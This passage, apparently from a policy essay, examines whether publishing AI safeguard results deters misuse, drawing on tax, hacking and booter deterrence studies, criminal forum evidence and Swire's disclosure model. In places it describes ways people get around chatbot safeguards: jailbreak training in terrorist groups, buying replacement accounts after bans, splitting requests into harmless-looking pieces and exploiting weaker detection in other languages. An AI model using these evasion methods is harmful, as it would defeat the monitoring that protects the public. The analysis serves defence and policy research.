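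The letter threatened close examination of a particular return, a much stronger message than a published detection rate. The high earners' reaction still matters for AI, because people with money and expertise can respond to scrutiny in ways other than giving up. A skilled misuser who reads about better monitoring might take more care to look legitimate.

A much larger experiment in Uruguay also measured what people believed. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017), Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with the country's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. They tested whether firms respond to audits as the expected-gain account predicts. Their main outcome was value added tax (VAT), which firms could evade fairly easily because the tax authority had to inspect paper invoices by hand.

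In the main experiment, 2,064 firms received a letter with only general information about the tax authority. Another 10,272 received the same letter with an added paragraph giving the chance of an audit within three years (11.7% on average) and the penalty for evasion (30.6% of the unpaid tax on average). The researchers compared firms that had received different letters, so receiving a letter could not by itself explain the results.

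Given these figures, firms had little financial reason to be honest. If an audit always uncovered the evasion, a firm that hid $100 of tax would have an 11.7% chance of having to pay $130.60, an average cost of about $15. The standard economic model predicts that firms in this position would evade all their VAT, but the estimated evasion rate in Uruguay was only 26%.

Firms that received the audit figures paid 6.3% more VAT over the next 12 months than firms that received the general letter. Bérgolo and colleagues calculate that evasion fell by about a quarter. Payments for earlier months rose by 38.1%, so some firms apparently corrected old returns.

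In a survey nine months after the letters, firms that had received no audit information estimated their chance of an audit at 40.7% on average, more than three times the true figure. Firms that had received that information estimated it at 35.2%. The letters had apparently lowered the perceived chance of an audit while increasing tax payments, which the expected-gain account cannot explain.

The number in the letter also made no clear difference. Bérgolo and colleagues had calculated each firm's figure from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so similar firms received different numbers. Letters stating the lowest audit chances, from 2% to 5%, increased payments by 8.8%, while those stating the highest, from 19% to 25%, increased them by 5.6%. In a separate group of high-risk firms, the tax authority told some that their chance of an audit in the following year was 25% and others that it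 was 50%. The firms told 50% paid slightly more, but the difference was of borderline significance, and the two groups had already differed before the letters arrived.

Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked through fear. A frightened person may react to the thought of an audit without considering how likely it is. The results of two other letters support this reading. One warned that evading taxes doubles the chance of an audit, and it increased payments by 7.4%. The other listed the schools, patrol cars and doctors' hours that the country could afford with less evasion. It increased payments by 4.3%, but this effect was not statistically significant.

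For a provider, this is the most encouraging result about accurate reporting. The tax authority gave firms a true and fairly low figure, and they behaved better even though they lowered their estimates. A system card may not have the same effect. The tax authority knew each firm's name and address, sent the letter by certified mail and could demand the money. Many people who misuse AI expect to remain anonymous, and providers don't send system cards to them individually.

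The evidence about beliefs is also weaker than the evidence about payments. Only 502 firms answered the relevant survey, 365 that had received the audit figures and 137 that hadn't. The researchers couldn't be sure that the person who answered was the owner who had read the letter. An average can also hide differences between firms, and a minority may have raised their estimates and paid more for that reason.

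### Warnings to hackers and website visitors

Hackers resemble AI misusers more than taxpayers do, because hackers can usually hide their identity. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon and colleagues (2014) set up computers solely to be attacked. Some displayed a warning banner to intruders after they got in, and the others did not. The banner did not change the actual chance of getting caught, so any effect had to come from the message.

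The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 break-ins, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768. The banner significantly shortened break-ins, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave immediately. Among repeated break-ins, the effect on duration was weaker on computers with a fast internet connection, perhaps because they are more useful to an attacker.

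Later experiments gave less support. In another paper by Maimon and co-authors, summarised in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders looked around the system or changed file permissions. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* reports a randomised trial of a message about surveillance. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, count this trial among three studies in which warnings did not change the number of first or repeated intrusions. They cite two studies in which intrusions became shorter.

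Moneva and Leukfeldt also relay the serious criticism that these experiments couldn't distinguish people from bots. A bot that breaks into thousands of computers doesn't read banners, so if many of the intruders were bots, the experiments would have underestimated the banners' effect on people.

Warnings had a larger effect on people trying to visit a website offering "barely legal" pornography. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment by Prichard and colleagues (2021) in which some warning banners halved the number of visits. The hackers had already broken in when they saw the warning, whereas these people had not yet committed themselves to anything. They may also have been less determined, and anyone who turned away could easily have gone to another website. The result shows that a warning can interrupt an attempt, but not that the person lost interest in such material.

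### Police adverts against attacks for hire

A booter is an illegal service that knocks a website or a person's internet connection offline by sending it more traffic than it can handle, which is called a denial-of-service attack. A month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20. Many customers are young people who play video games. Like a chatbot, a booter lets someone with little technical skill do something that would otherwise take expertise.

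From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts warned that these attacks are illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured attacks using a network of decoy servers and compared the UK trend with the trend in the US, where the adverts did not appear.

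Attacks were growing in both countries during 2017. On a scale that set each country's attacks to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the trend was 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. While the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1, so attacks in the UK stopped growing. Collier and colleagues concluded that the adverts caused a clear and lasting reduction. Collins (2019), writing for the University of Cambridge, reports that the National Crime Agency and the FBI used the research to shape their strategies against booters.

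Moneva and Leukfeldt report that people saw the adverts about 12,700 times in the first month but clicked only 517 times, or about 4%. If the adverts worked, most of the effect probably came from the short warning in the search results.

Moneva and Leukfeldt then tested whether the effect would appear elsewhere. They studied seven campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden during 2021 and 2022, using the same Cambridge research centre's data on more than two million attacks. They compared each country with similar countries that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36.1% in Portugal but rose by 29.6% during the second Dutch campaign, so there is no sign of a common effect.

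One explanation for the difference is that while the British adverts were running, the National Crime Agency was also visiting potential offenders at home and inviting them to workshops. A visit shows a young person that the police know who they are, which an advert can't do. The first effect of the adverts may also have been partly due to chance, which a comparison of only two countries does little to rule out.

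The later study also has weaknesses. It counted attacks by the victim's country because the researchers did not know where the attackers lived. In data from one booter, 48.1% of attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If that is typical, the Dutch adverts could not have reached the people behind about half of the attacks on Dutch targets. Some of the adverts also appealed to fairness among gamers instead of warning about the law. Even so, the lack of a consistent result across seven campaigns is a better guide than the success of one.

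Neither study asked booter customers what they believed. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a later international operation against booters using attack records and discussions on underground forums and Telegram channels. Such discussions could help researchers tell whether customers have become afraid or can't find a working service.

### How long do the effects last?

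In Uruguay, the audit figures increased VAT payments by 5.7% to 8.7% in each quarter of the first year. In the second year, the effect was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. Bérgolo and colleagues cite an earlier tax experiment by Pomeranz (2015), in which a deterrence letter increased payments by 7.6% but had almost no effect by the 18th month.

Beliefs can fade even faster. Bérgolo and colleagues cite Cavallo and co-authors, who found that new information lost about half its effect on people's beliefs within three months. At that rate, only a sixteenth of the effect would remain after a year. The effect on tax payments lasted longer, perhaps because a firm that has corrected its accounts can't easily go back to the old figures without attracting attention. Someone who puts off misusing a chatbot doesn't have that reason to keep holding off.

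Collier and colleagues also measured how long the number of attacks stayed lower after actions against booters. The table lists the five actions that coincided with a significant fall in attacks worldwide.

| Action | Average fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
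| A court sentences a creator of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, alongside other police actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI announces three arrests and the seizure of 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |

The vDOS sentencing is the closest case in the table to a deterrent message alone, because it did not close any service. Its effect lasted only three weeks. The two longest effects followed actions that made booters harder to find or use. This suggests that the effect of news about punishment fades quickly unless misuse also becomes more difficult.

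However, the evidence for that pattern is limited. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected trend, then matched them with known events. This method is good at finding police actions that preceded a fall, but other well-publicised cases had no matching fall. For instance, attacks did not change significantly when a court sentenced the operator of another booter in April 2017. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from prominent court cases.

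Publicity can also provoke people. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, which Collier and colleagues attribute to revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

If a provider publishes a system card when it releases a model and then nothing for a year, any deterrent effect will therefore probably fade well before the next card. Regular publication would renew the message, though people may pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times.

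### Lawful users who stay away

A message that frightens offenders can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) studied this using Wikipedia page views. It found that views of articles on sensitive subjects related to terrorism fell immediately after newspapers began reporting on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013, and that the longer-term trend in views also changed.

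Reading these articles was legal before and after June 2013, and the surveillance had started long before the news about it, so the news changed only how much people knew. Penney's study is therefore evidence that belief can change behaviour when actual surveillance stays the same. Most of the people whose behaviour changed were presumably students, journalists and curious readers, but view counts don't identify readers, and a few of those who stayed away may have had harmful plans. The study was also not an experiment, so public interest in terrorism may have been falling for other reasons.

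Law-abiding people may even be easier to frighten than offenders. In Kasper and Alm's experiment, participants who had been relatively honest before an audit responded most strongly to it. The police adverts had a similar problem, since many people who search for booters will never attack anyone.

Someone with a legitimate question about a pathogen or a piece of malware may decide not to ask a chatbot after reading that the company monitors such conversations and sometimes calls the police. A false positive rate would not include this person, because there was no request to block. To measure how much legitimate use its publicity deters, a provider would have to look for changes in how often people ask about sensitive but lawful subjects, as Penney did.

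### How far does this carry over to AI misuse?

Most of these studies tested the fear of punishment, whereas AI safeguards mainly deter by denial, which means leading people to expect that an attempt will fail. None of the experiments told people that an attempt would probably fail and then measured whether they tried. The closest evidence comes from the actions against booters. Attacks stayed low for weeks after the FBI's operation in December 2018. Collier and colleagues thought that the publicity had put off some customers while others could not find a working service, so the drop may reflect actual failure as well as the expectation of it.

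Of the different kinds of misusers, casual ones most closely resemble the people studied in this research. A teenager who types a harmful request out of curiosity or anger is like someone who searches for a booter or visits a dubious website. Warnings shown at that moment worked well in Prichard and colleagues' experiment and may have worked in the UK, although the later advert campaigns are a reason for caution. ChatGPT's warning about child abuse images appears at a similar moment, but a published refusal rate probably reaches few of these people.

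People who use AI for crime will probably respond less to published figures. In the banner experiments, the warning did not reduce the number of break-ins, though it shortened them. Booter operators told researchers in 2014 that they were unconcerned about the police. Professional criminals also test their methods repeatedly and learn from the results how good a safeguard is, so a published figure adds little to what they know.

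Taxpayers responded more reliably, and one important difference is that the authorities knew their identities. If an AI provider checked identities, its users would be in a more similar position. The same warning about monitoring might then deter more people, because a ban or a referral to the police could affect them beyond a single account. Such checks would also frighten away some lawful users.

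None of these studies recruited people who were planning violence for a cause, and firms that hide some of their sales or gamers who want to knock a rival offline are poor substitutes. The high earners in Minnesota offer slight evidence that capable people may respond to scrutiny by changing tactics. A patient attacker who expects to spend months on a project also has time to test a model's safeguards before relying on it, and whether they hold in those tests will matter most to him.

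## What is known about people who try to misuse AI?

No study appears to have measured whether publishing safeguard results changes how often people try to misuse AI. The evidence is indirect and comes from messages criminals have written to each other about chatbots, interviews with former members of a terrorist group, and the investigation of a mass shooting, which revealed what one user did after being banned. Most of this evidence concerns safeguards that people had already run into, so it shows more about how people respond to being blocked than about whether a safeguard's reputation deters them.

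### What criminals write about safeguards

The most extensive evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, two of whom also studied the police adverts against booters. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found about 98,000 AI-related discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely and later added discussions up to July 2026.

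Early users had some success with jailbreaks. After late 2024, many complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Discussion then moved towards jailbreaking open-weight models, which people run on their own computers and companies cannot patch remotely. These models were slower and generally much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hold back large-scale misuse by novices, though people can often get around them. They also write that safeguards cannot deter motivated attackers.

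This is evidence for deterrence by denial, but the forum members seem to have judged safeguards by trying them and telling each other the results. Many reported, for example, that the Chinese model DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than US models. Hughes and colleagues don't describe anyone citing a provider's published figures, though they were not studying reactions to system cards.

There is less evidence about whether people fear being monitored. Some forum users pointed out that the police can watch them through chatbots. In early 2023 the seller of an illicit chatbot advertised "privacy focus" and promised that customers could break the law without anyone tracing them. A seller would have little reason to promise this unless some buyers worried about being traced, but nobody has measured how common the worry is or how many people it stops.

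Bans seem to be a smaller obstacle. The forums have an active trade in chatbot accounts, and users ask for help evading bans just as they used to for social media. If someone can buy another account, a ban may cost them little more than its price. But many buyers want a cheap premium account because they have hit their usage limits, not because they were banned. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues also noticed more fraudsters selling access to Claude that they didn't have, which makes buying a replacement account riskier.

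Many criminals also don't need a jailbreak. When AI helped with programming, it was mostly with ordinary tasks, such as fixing errors, and mostly for people who could already program. Ready-made attack scripts that had circulated for years helped novices more than AI did. A published refusal rate for malware requests is irrelevant to someone who asks only innocent-looking questions, and a novice who gives up on a chatbot can still use the old scripts.

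Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track the price of illicit AI services to see how well safeguards work. One seller in 2023 charged $1 for a fake nude image of a real person. If safeguards improve, such images become harder to make and the price should rise. AI providers don't control these prices, so the prices would be a useful check on the providers' own figures. They would be harder to interpret as a measure of deterrence, because publicity that frightened buyers away would reduce demand and might lower the price.

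The forums are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about closed groups or people who work alone. Someone who has found a profitable method also has a reason not to post about it. The researchers did not interview forum members or ask them to estimate their chance of getting caught.

### Training to get past safeguards

Terrorist groups resemble the people in most deterrence studies even less. AI Frontiers mentions reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members in jailbreaking. The claim comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a report by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They described AI units in both of the group's factions and the use of six chatbots, including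 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ISIS had reportedly offered jailbreak training since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders in Nigeria.

eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told the news agency AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers had thought. She made a more limited claim about safeguards, writing that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", according to ADF Magazine. The quotation does not cover how often users failed or how much effort success took.

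The evidence is testimony from former members, who may exaggerate or repeat what others told them. Accounts of the study disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Providers strengthened their safeguards considerably in 2025, so testimony from 2023 would be weak evidence of the obstacles a member would face today.

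Even so, a group that organises training has decided the obstacles are worth overcoming. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If working without a chatbot makes a fighter more likely to blow himself up, he has good reason to put up with many refusals. He also has little reason to fear a ban or a referral to the police, because he is already fighting the state. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* asks whether safeguards can hold against trained networks with technical support and multiple accounts.

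The study can't rule out that safeguards deter some terrorists, because it covers a group that adopted AI. A group that considered chatbots and decided they were too risky would not appear in it. HSToday also reports that some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but that the group's use of AI remained conventional. Safeguards may have helped keep it conventional, but so may a lack of materials, expertise or interest among the group's leaders.

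### What people do after a block or a ban

When a provider blocks someone, that person can give up, rephrase the request, open another account or go elsewhere. Providers see only some of these responses. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The Associated Press account of the case, carried by Boston 25 News, ends with the block. The applicant may have dropped the project, written the application without help or used another chatbot. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines, so the applicant may not have intended any harm.

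The Tumbler Ridge case is one of the few in which the public knows what a user did after being banned. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it learned of the suspect's second ChatGPT account only after the suspect's name became public, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). So the ban neither discouraged this person from using ChatGPT nor kept them off it. The public knows about this return because of the killings that followed, so the case can't show how often banned users come back.

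Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) write in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that attackers also split a job into pieces that each look harmless. Their employer, Scale, therefore grades whole conversations and counts three partial answers as a failure if they add up to a working tool. A provider that counted only refused requests might think a person had given up when they had started asking for smaller pieces.

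Providers could learn more by tracking how many banned users return. They could publish the share who return within 90 days, with separate figures for users banned for violence, hacking and other reasons. The true share would be higher, because a provider can count only the returning users it recognises. A low figure could mean that few people return or that the provider is bad at recognising them.

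### Where a deterred person can go

The alternatives differed widely in Scale's own test. In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The prompts were written by people and covered eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model to cooperate. Another AI model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model gave such answers to 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every leading closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) did so for under 16%, and the best two for under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

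Oathout and colleagues write that an attacker refused by one model will turn to a more permissive one. That is plausible, and the shift towards offline models on the forums fits it, but they tested models' responses and did not follow any attackers. The closed models also differed in how often they refused. If one provider refuses almost everything and another answers 15% of such prompts, someone deterred by the first can switch to the second.

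The 44% doesn't measure how useful the answers were. A weaker model may comply with a request for an attack program but write one that fails. Each prompt was also a single message, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Scale sells red-teaming to AI companies, so it benefits if readers think the problem is serious, but it also published results favorable to several closed models.

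The value of deterrence depends on what alternatives a person has. In the earlier example, a person values success at 100, spends 5 on an attempt and loses 20 if the provider catches them. They stop trying when they think the detection rate is above 79%. Now suppose they could run a less capable open-weight model at home, where no provider would monitor them. They value what it can do at only 30, and using it takes time and equipment worth 10. They would expect to gain 20 from it, so they would switch to it once they think the provider's detection rate is above about 63%.

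The alternative makes it easier for the provider to drive this person away, but it also makes doing so less useful. This example assumes that the harm they cause is proportional to the value they place on success. If the provider's safeguards really catch 50% of attempts, the expected harm is 50 when the person uses the provider's model and 30 when they work at home, so driving them away helps. If the safeguards catch 90%, the expected harm on the provider's model is only 10, so the provider would prevent more harm if the person tried its model, failed and gave up.

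Some people would keep trying after failing, which weakens this argument for the strict provider. But once a person moves to a private computer, the provider can no longer notice a pattern in their requests or warn the police.

Some offenders involved with child sexual abuse material already seem to prefer private tools. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) found that users of dark-web forums usually discussed image generators they could install locally rather than cloud services. With a local tool, no provider can refuse a request or report the user, so this preference is compatible with both deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, though in either case the offenders had changed tools instead of giving up.

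### Police referrals and lawsuits

A penalty beyond a ban could matter more to people who can easily replace an account. OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge suspect in 2025. In her letter of February 2026, O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Evan Solomon, the minister who received the letter, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

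OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but this figure doesn't show how likely a dangerous user is to be referred. The company gave no breakdown of the referrals (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Regular reports, due to begin in early 2027, would be more informative if they included how many flagged accounts staff considered for referral and what the police did with the cases they received.

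News about the shooting could have made people more or less worried about being caught misusing ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have asked them what they concluded. Readers learned that OpenAI detects violent conversations, but also that it had not called the police and had missed a second account. Someone planning violence might conclude that it is dangerous to confide in ChatGPT, or that opening a new account is enough to avoid detection.

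A referral can also be useful without deterring anyone, because the police may stop an attack the person still intends to carry out. This matters most for people who don't expect to survive, since the threat of prosecution may mean very little to them. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the Tumbler Ridge suspect died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound. A visit from the police might still have prevented that attack.

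The courts may push providers to refer more people to the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The claims, set out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), are all untested, and the case depends on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company. If the province wins, providers will have a strong reason to call the police in doubtful cases. That could deter more of the people who hear about it, but it could also lead the police to visit more innocent users.

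Companies can also sue people who misuse their AI services. Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139, which it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get into AI services and reselling the access. In February 2025, it publicly named four alleged members. Public naming penalizes anonymous users in a way that a ban can't. However, it threatens only people the company can identify, and a single lawsuit can't show whether other resellers stopped.

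### Why a change in detected misuse is ambiguous

A provider cannot tell whether publicising its safeguards deters misuse just from a fall in the misuse it detects. The number of attempts it detects is the number people make multiplied by the detection rate, and publicity can affect both. In the invented example below, a provider starts with 1,000 attempts and detects half of them.

| What happens next | Attempts | Detection rate | Detected attempts |
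|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Some people give up | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| Some people move to another provider | 600 | 50% | 300 |
| People hide their intentions better | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Some people give up and detection improves | 800 | 75% | 600 |
| More people try | 1,200 | 50% | 600 |

A fall to 300 detected attempts could mean that 400 attempts no longer happen, that they happen elsewhere, or that the provider has become worse at detecting them. Detected attempts could also rise to 600 despite successful deterrence if the provider improved its detection at the same time. Publicity may also drive away careless people first, leaving those who are harder to catch.

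Real figures are even harder to interpret, because many of the 11.4 million bans Anthropic reported may be unrelated to misuse. To measure deterrence, the company would need to know how many bans there would have been without the publicity.

### An experiment that could measure deterrence

A provider could find out by showing users different true messages, assigned at random. The participants could be people flagged for low-level misuse, such as asking for simple malware. The experiment would exclude anyone whose conversation suggests imminent violence, child abuse or a serious weapons project, because those cases need a full response immediately.

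One group would see the ordinary refusal. A second would also see a statement that the provider reviews conversations and bans people for misuse. A third would see all of this plus the latest red-team results, including the number of failures. All three groups would have the same safeguards. Comparing the second group with the first would show whether the warning reduces further attempts. Comparing the third with the second would show whether adding the results strengthens or weakens the warning's effect.

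The provider would then count harmful requests over the next 90 days with a detector that does not change, such as a copy of one classifier kept at the same version and threshold and run on every participant's requests. This copy would be used only for counting, and it would count harmful requests whether or not the model answered them. The product's safeguards could continue to improve, provided that they improved equally for everyone.

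A fixed detector can still miss people who respond to a warning by wording their requests more carefully. To check, staff could read a random sample of conversations from each group without knowing which message the user had seen. Random samples work better here than in ordinary traffic because these people have already triggered a flag. If staff found that the detector missed more harmful requests in the warned groups, some of the apparent deterrence would be people hiding their misuse rather than stopping.

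Displacement is harder to measure. A person who stops making harmful requests but still uses the chatbot for homework hasn't abandoned the provider, but someone who disappears may have opened a new account or moved to a competitor. Several providers could run the experiment together and compare how many participants reappear, if they could match accounts while protecting people's privacy. They still couldn't see what someone does with an open-weight model at home. A short survey could ask participants how likely they think detection is, although the people of most interest may not answer honestly.

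If 10% of the ordinary group made another harmful request within 90 days, the experiment would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 8% would require only about 3,200 in each group. A large provider could probably find that many people for common kinds of misuse.

Messages to individuals test the effect of warnings more directly than the effect of publication, since few misusers will open a system card. To test publicity, a provider could advertise its monitoring in 20 randomly chosen regions, leave 20 others without adverts, and compare the change in harmful requests per 100,000 active users. Unlike the researchers who studied the European booter adverts, the provider would know roughly where its users were. The measured difference would probably understate the effect, because people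 in different regions talk to each other online and some hide their location.

An independent ethics board should approve either experiment. Researchers could not ask participants for consent beforehand, because asking would warn them about monitoring, so the board would have to judge whether the experiment was acceptable without consent. Every message would have to be true, and no group could get weaker safeguards or a lower chance of a police referral. Outside researchers should publish their plan in advance, analyse the data without users' names and stop early if one message clearly increased harmful requests. They should also count lawful questions about sensitive subjects, in case the warnings frighten away students and security professionals.

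Even a large provider would struggle to study the most dangerous users this way. If only one participant in 1,000 made a serious attempt, each group would need about 350,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate. People planning a biological attack are presumably much rarer than that, and the experiment would exclude any the provider recognised.

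## When does publishing a safeguard's failures help attackers?

A report of a safeguard failure can make misuse look more likely to succeed. It can also make misuse easier, because an attacker who learns where the safeguards are weak may save weeks of searching. But if the provider publishes nothing, people who could fix the weakness or protect themselves from it may never hear of it.

Computer security specialists have long argued about whether to disclose a system's weaknesses. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) begins with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Open-source programmers and encryption experts say there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can inspect a system will find its faults, while military planners say that "loose lips sink ships". Swire argues that each side is right in some circumstances, and he uses his model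 to try to identify them.

### Swire's four cases

Swire judges a disclosure by its effects on attackers and defenders. It helps attackers if it reveals a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It helps defenders if it teaches them how to fix the weakness or alerts more of them to it. This gives four cases: a disclosure can help only attackers, only defenders, both or neither.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
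|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

Publishing an encryption method fits the open source case, since experts can look for mistakes in it while attackers still lack the secret key. Announcing a warship's route fits the military case. One bank warning all the others about a new kind of fraud is information sharing, since the banks can prepare for the fraud but any fraudster who sees the warning can copy it. Printing another copy of a street map fits the public domain case, since it changes very little for anyone.

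Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many separate users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to install a fix. An army, by contrast, knows who its soldiers are and can give them orders.

When a chatbot runs on its provider's own computers, the provider can repair the safeguards for every user at once, so it doesn't need to publicize a weakness to spread the repair. Other providers' chatbots may have the same weakness, but there are few enough providers to warn privately, for instance under an embargo. Copies of an open-weight model are run all over the world by people the developer doesn't know, so a public warning may be the only way to reach them, though it also reaches anyone who wants to exploit the weakness.

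Swire also considers how disclosure can deter attackers. A homeowner who puts up a sign about a burglar alarm gives burglars true information about the house's defences, and some of them will choose another house. A single report on an AI safeguard could both deter attackers and help them. The news that Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak might discourage attackers, while a list of everything it tried would save them from repeating failed attempts.

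### How long can a provider keep a weakness secret?

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. A pit hidden under leaves may catch the first soldier to cross a field, but the others will walk around it. Secrecy protects much less when attackers can easily test a defence many times and learn from each attempt. Swire thinks this is common in computer security, where hackers can keep attacking firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods.

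When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can try again within seconds, so a provider that hides a weakness in the chatbot's refusals may only delay its discovery.

How long attackers take to find a gap themselves depends partly on how much they learn from each attempt, a variable in Swire's model. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes his point that secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance. This suggests that providers should not treat all their safeguards alike. A user who gets a refusal knows immediately that the blocking layer has worked. With offline monitoring, the user may learn nothing for days, and even a ban need not reveal which message caused it. Attackers would therefore take longer to notice a gap in monitoring than a gap in refusals, so they would learn more if the provider published the monitoring gap.

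Attackers also can't always repeat their attempts. In a mailing-list debate about Swire's work, someone objected that attackers can run any program as often as they like. Swire replied that this isn't true of software on somebody else's system if the attacker doesn't have continuous access (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Providers run their chatbots on their own systems and can interrupt access with bans and identity checks.

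Suppose an attacker has 200 ideas for getting past a safeguard, only one of which works, and each takes a minute to try. With unlimited attempts, the attacker needs about 100 minutes on average to find the one that works. If a published report narrows the search to ten ideas, the average drops to about five minutes, which saves the attacker roughly an hour and a half.

Now suppose the provider closes the account after every five attempts, and opening a new one takes six hours. The average search takes about 119 hours without the report and about three hours with it, so the same report saves the attacker nearly 116 hours. Bans and identity checks make secrecy more valuable, so a provider that enforces them well has more reason to withhold details.

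This advantage shrinks if attackers share accounts and results, as members of cybercrime forums do. Twenty people who each lose one account can learn as much as one person who loses twenty, and they can learn it faster.

### Four things a provider might publish

The table applies Swire's framework to an AI model that runs on the provider's computers. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects for AI safeguards.

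| Information | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall detection rate | Little | Little for repairs, more for oversight | Public domain |
| Detection rate by type of harm | Some | A lot | Open source or information sharing |
| Existence of an unfixed failure | Some, or a lot if they know where to look | Depends on who else can act | Information sharing or military |
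| Method behind an unfixed failure | A lot | Little, if only the provider can repair it | Military |

An overall detection rate of 90% doesn't reveal which requests escape detection. It could still encourage people who consider a 10% chance of evading detection worth the risk, but it doesn't make their attempts more likely to succeed. The rate also gives engineers little help in fixing the safeguard. It mainly helps customers and regulators, who can press a provider with a poor rate to improve.

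A separate rate for each type of harm is more useful to defenders because it shows where the safeguards need work. It helps attackers less, because someone who wants to break into a bank won't switch to biological weapons just because a provider's safeguards are weaker there. Rates that compare different ways of reaching the same goal are more dangerous, because an attacker can easily change the language of a request or use a different product from the same provider. From a table showing that the safeguards catch 95% of hacking requests in English but 60% in another language, he would learn to make his requests in the second language.

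Anthropic has published figures showing that Claude answered more harmful test requests through the API than on claude.ai. Anyone with access to both could discover that difference by trying them, so publishing it probably reveals little. Publishing a safeguard's weakness in a rare language could reveal more if few attackers have thought to test that language.

When a provider announces that an unfixed failure exists, attackers learn that a search for it could succeed. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak, and that he would have a 10% chance of finding it if it existed. He therefore puts his chance of success at 2%. If the provider confirms that such a jailbreak exists, his estimate rises to 10%, even if the provider reveals nothing about how it works. The announcement matters less if everyone already assumes that every model has one.

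Customers might use the same announcement to take precautions. A company that uses a model to answer emails could have employees check the replies until the provider fixes the failure. Members of the public usually can't take such precautions, which is a reason to tell affected customers first and announce the failure publicly after the fix.

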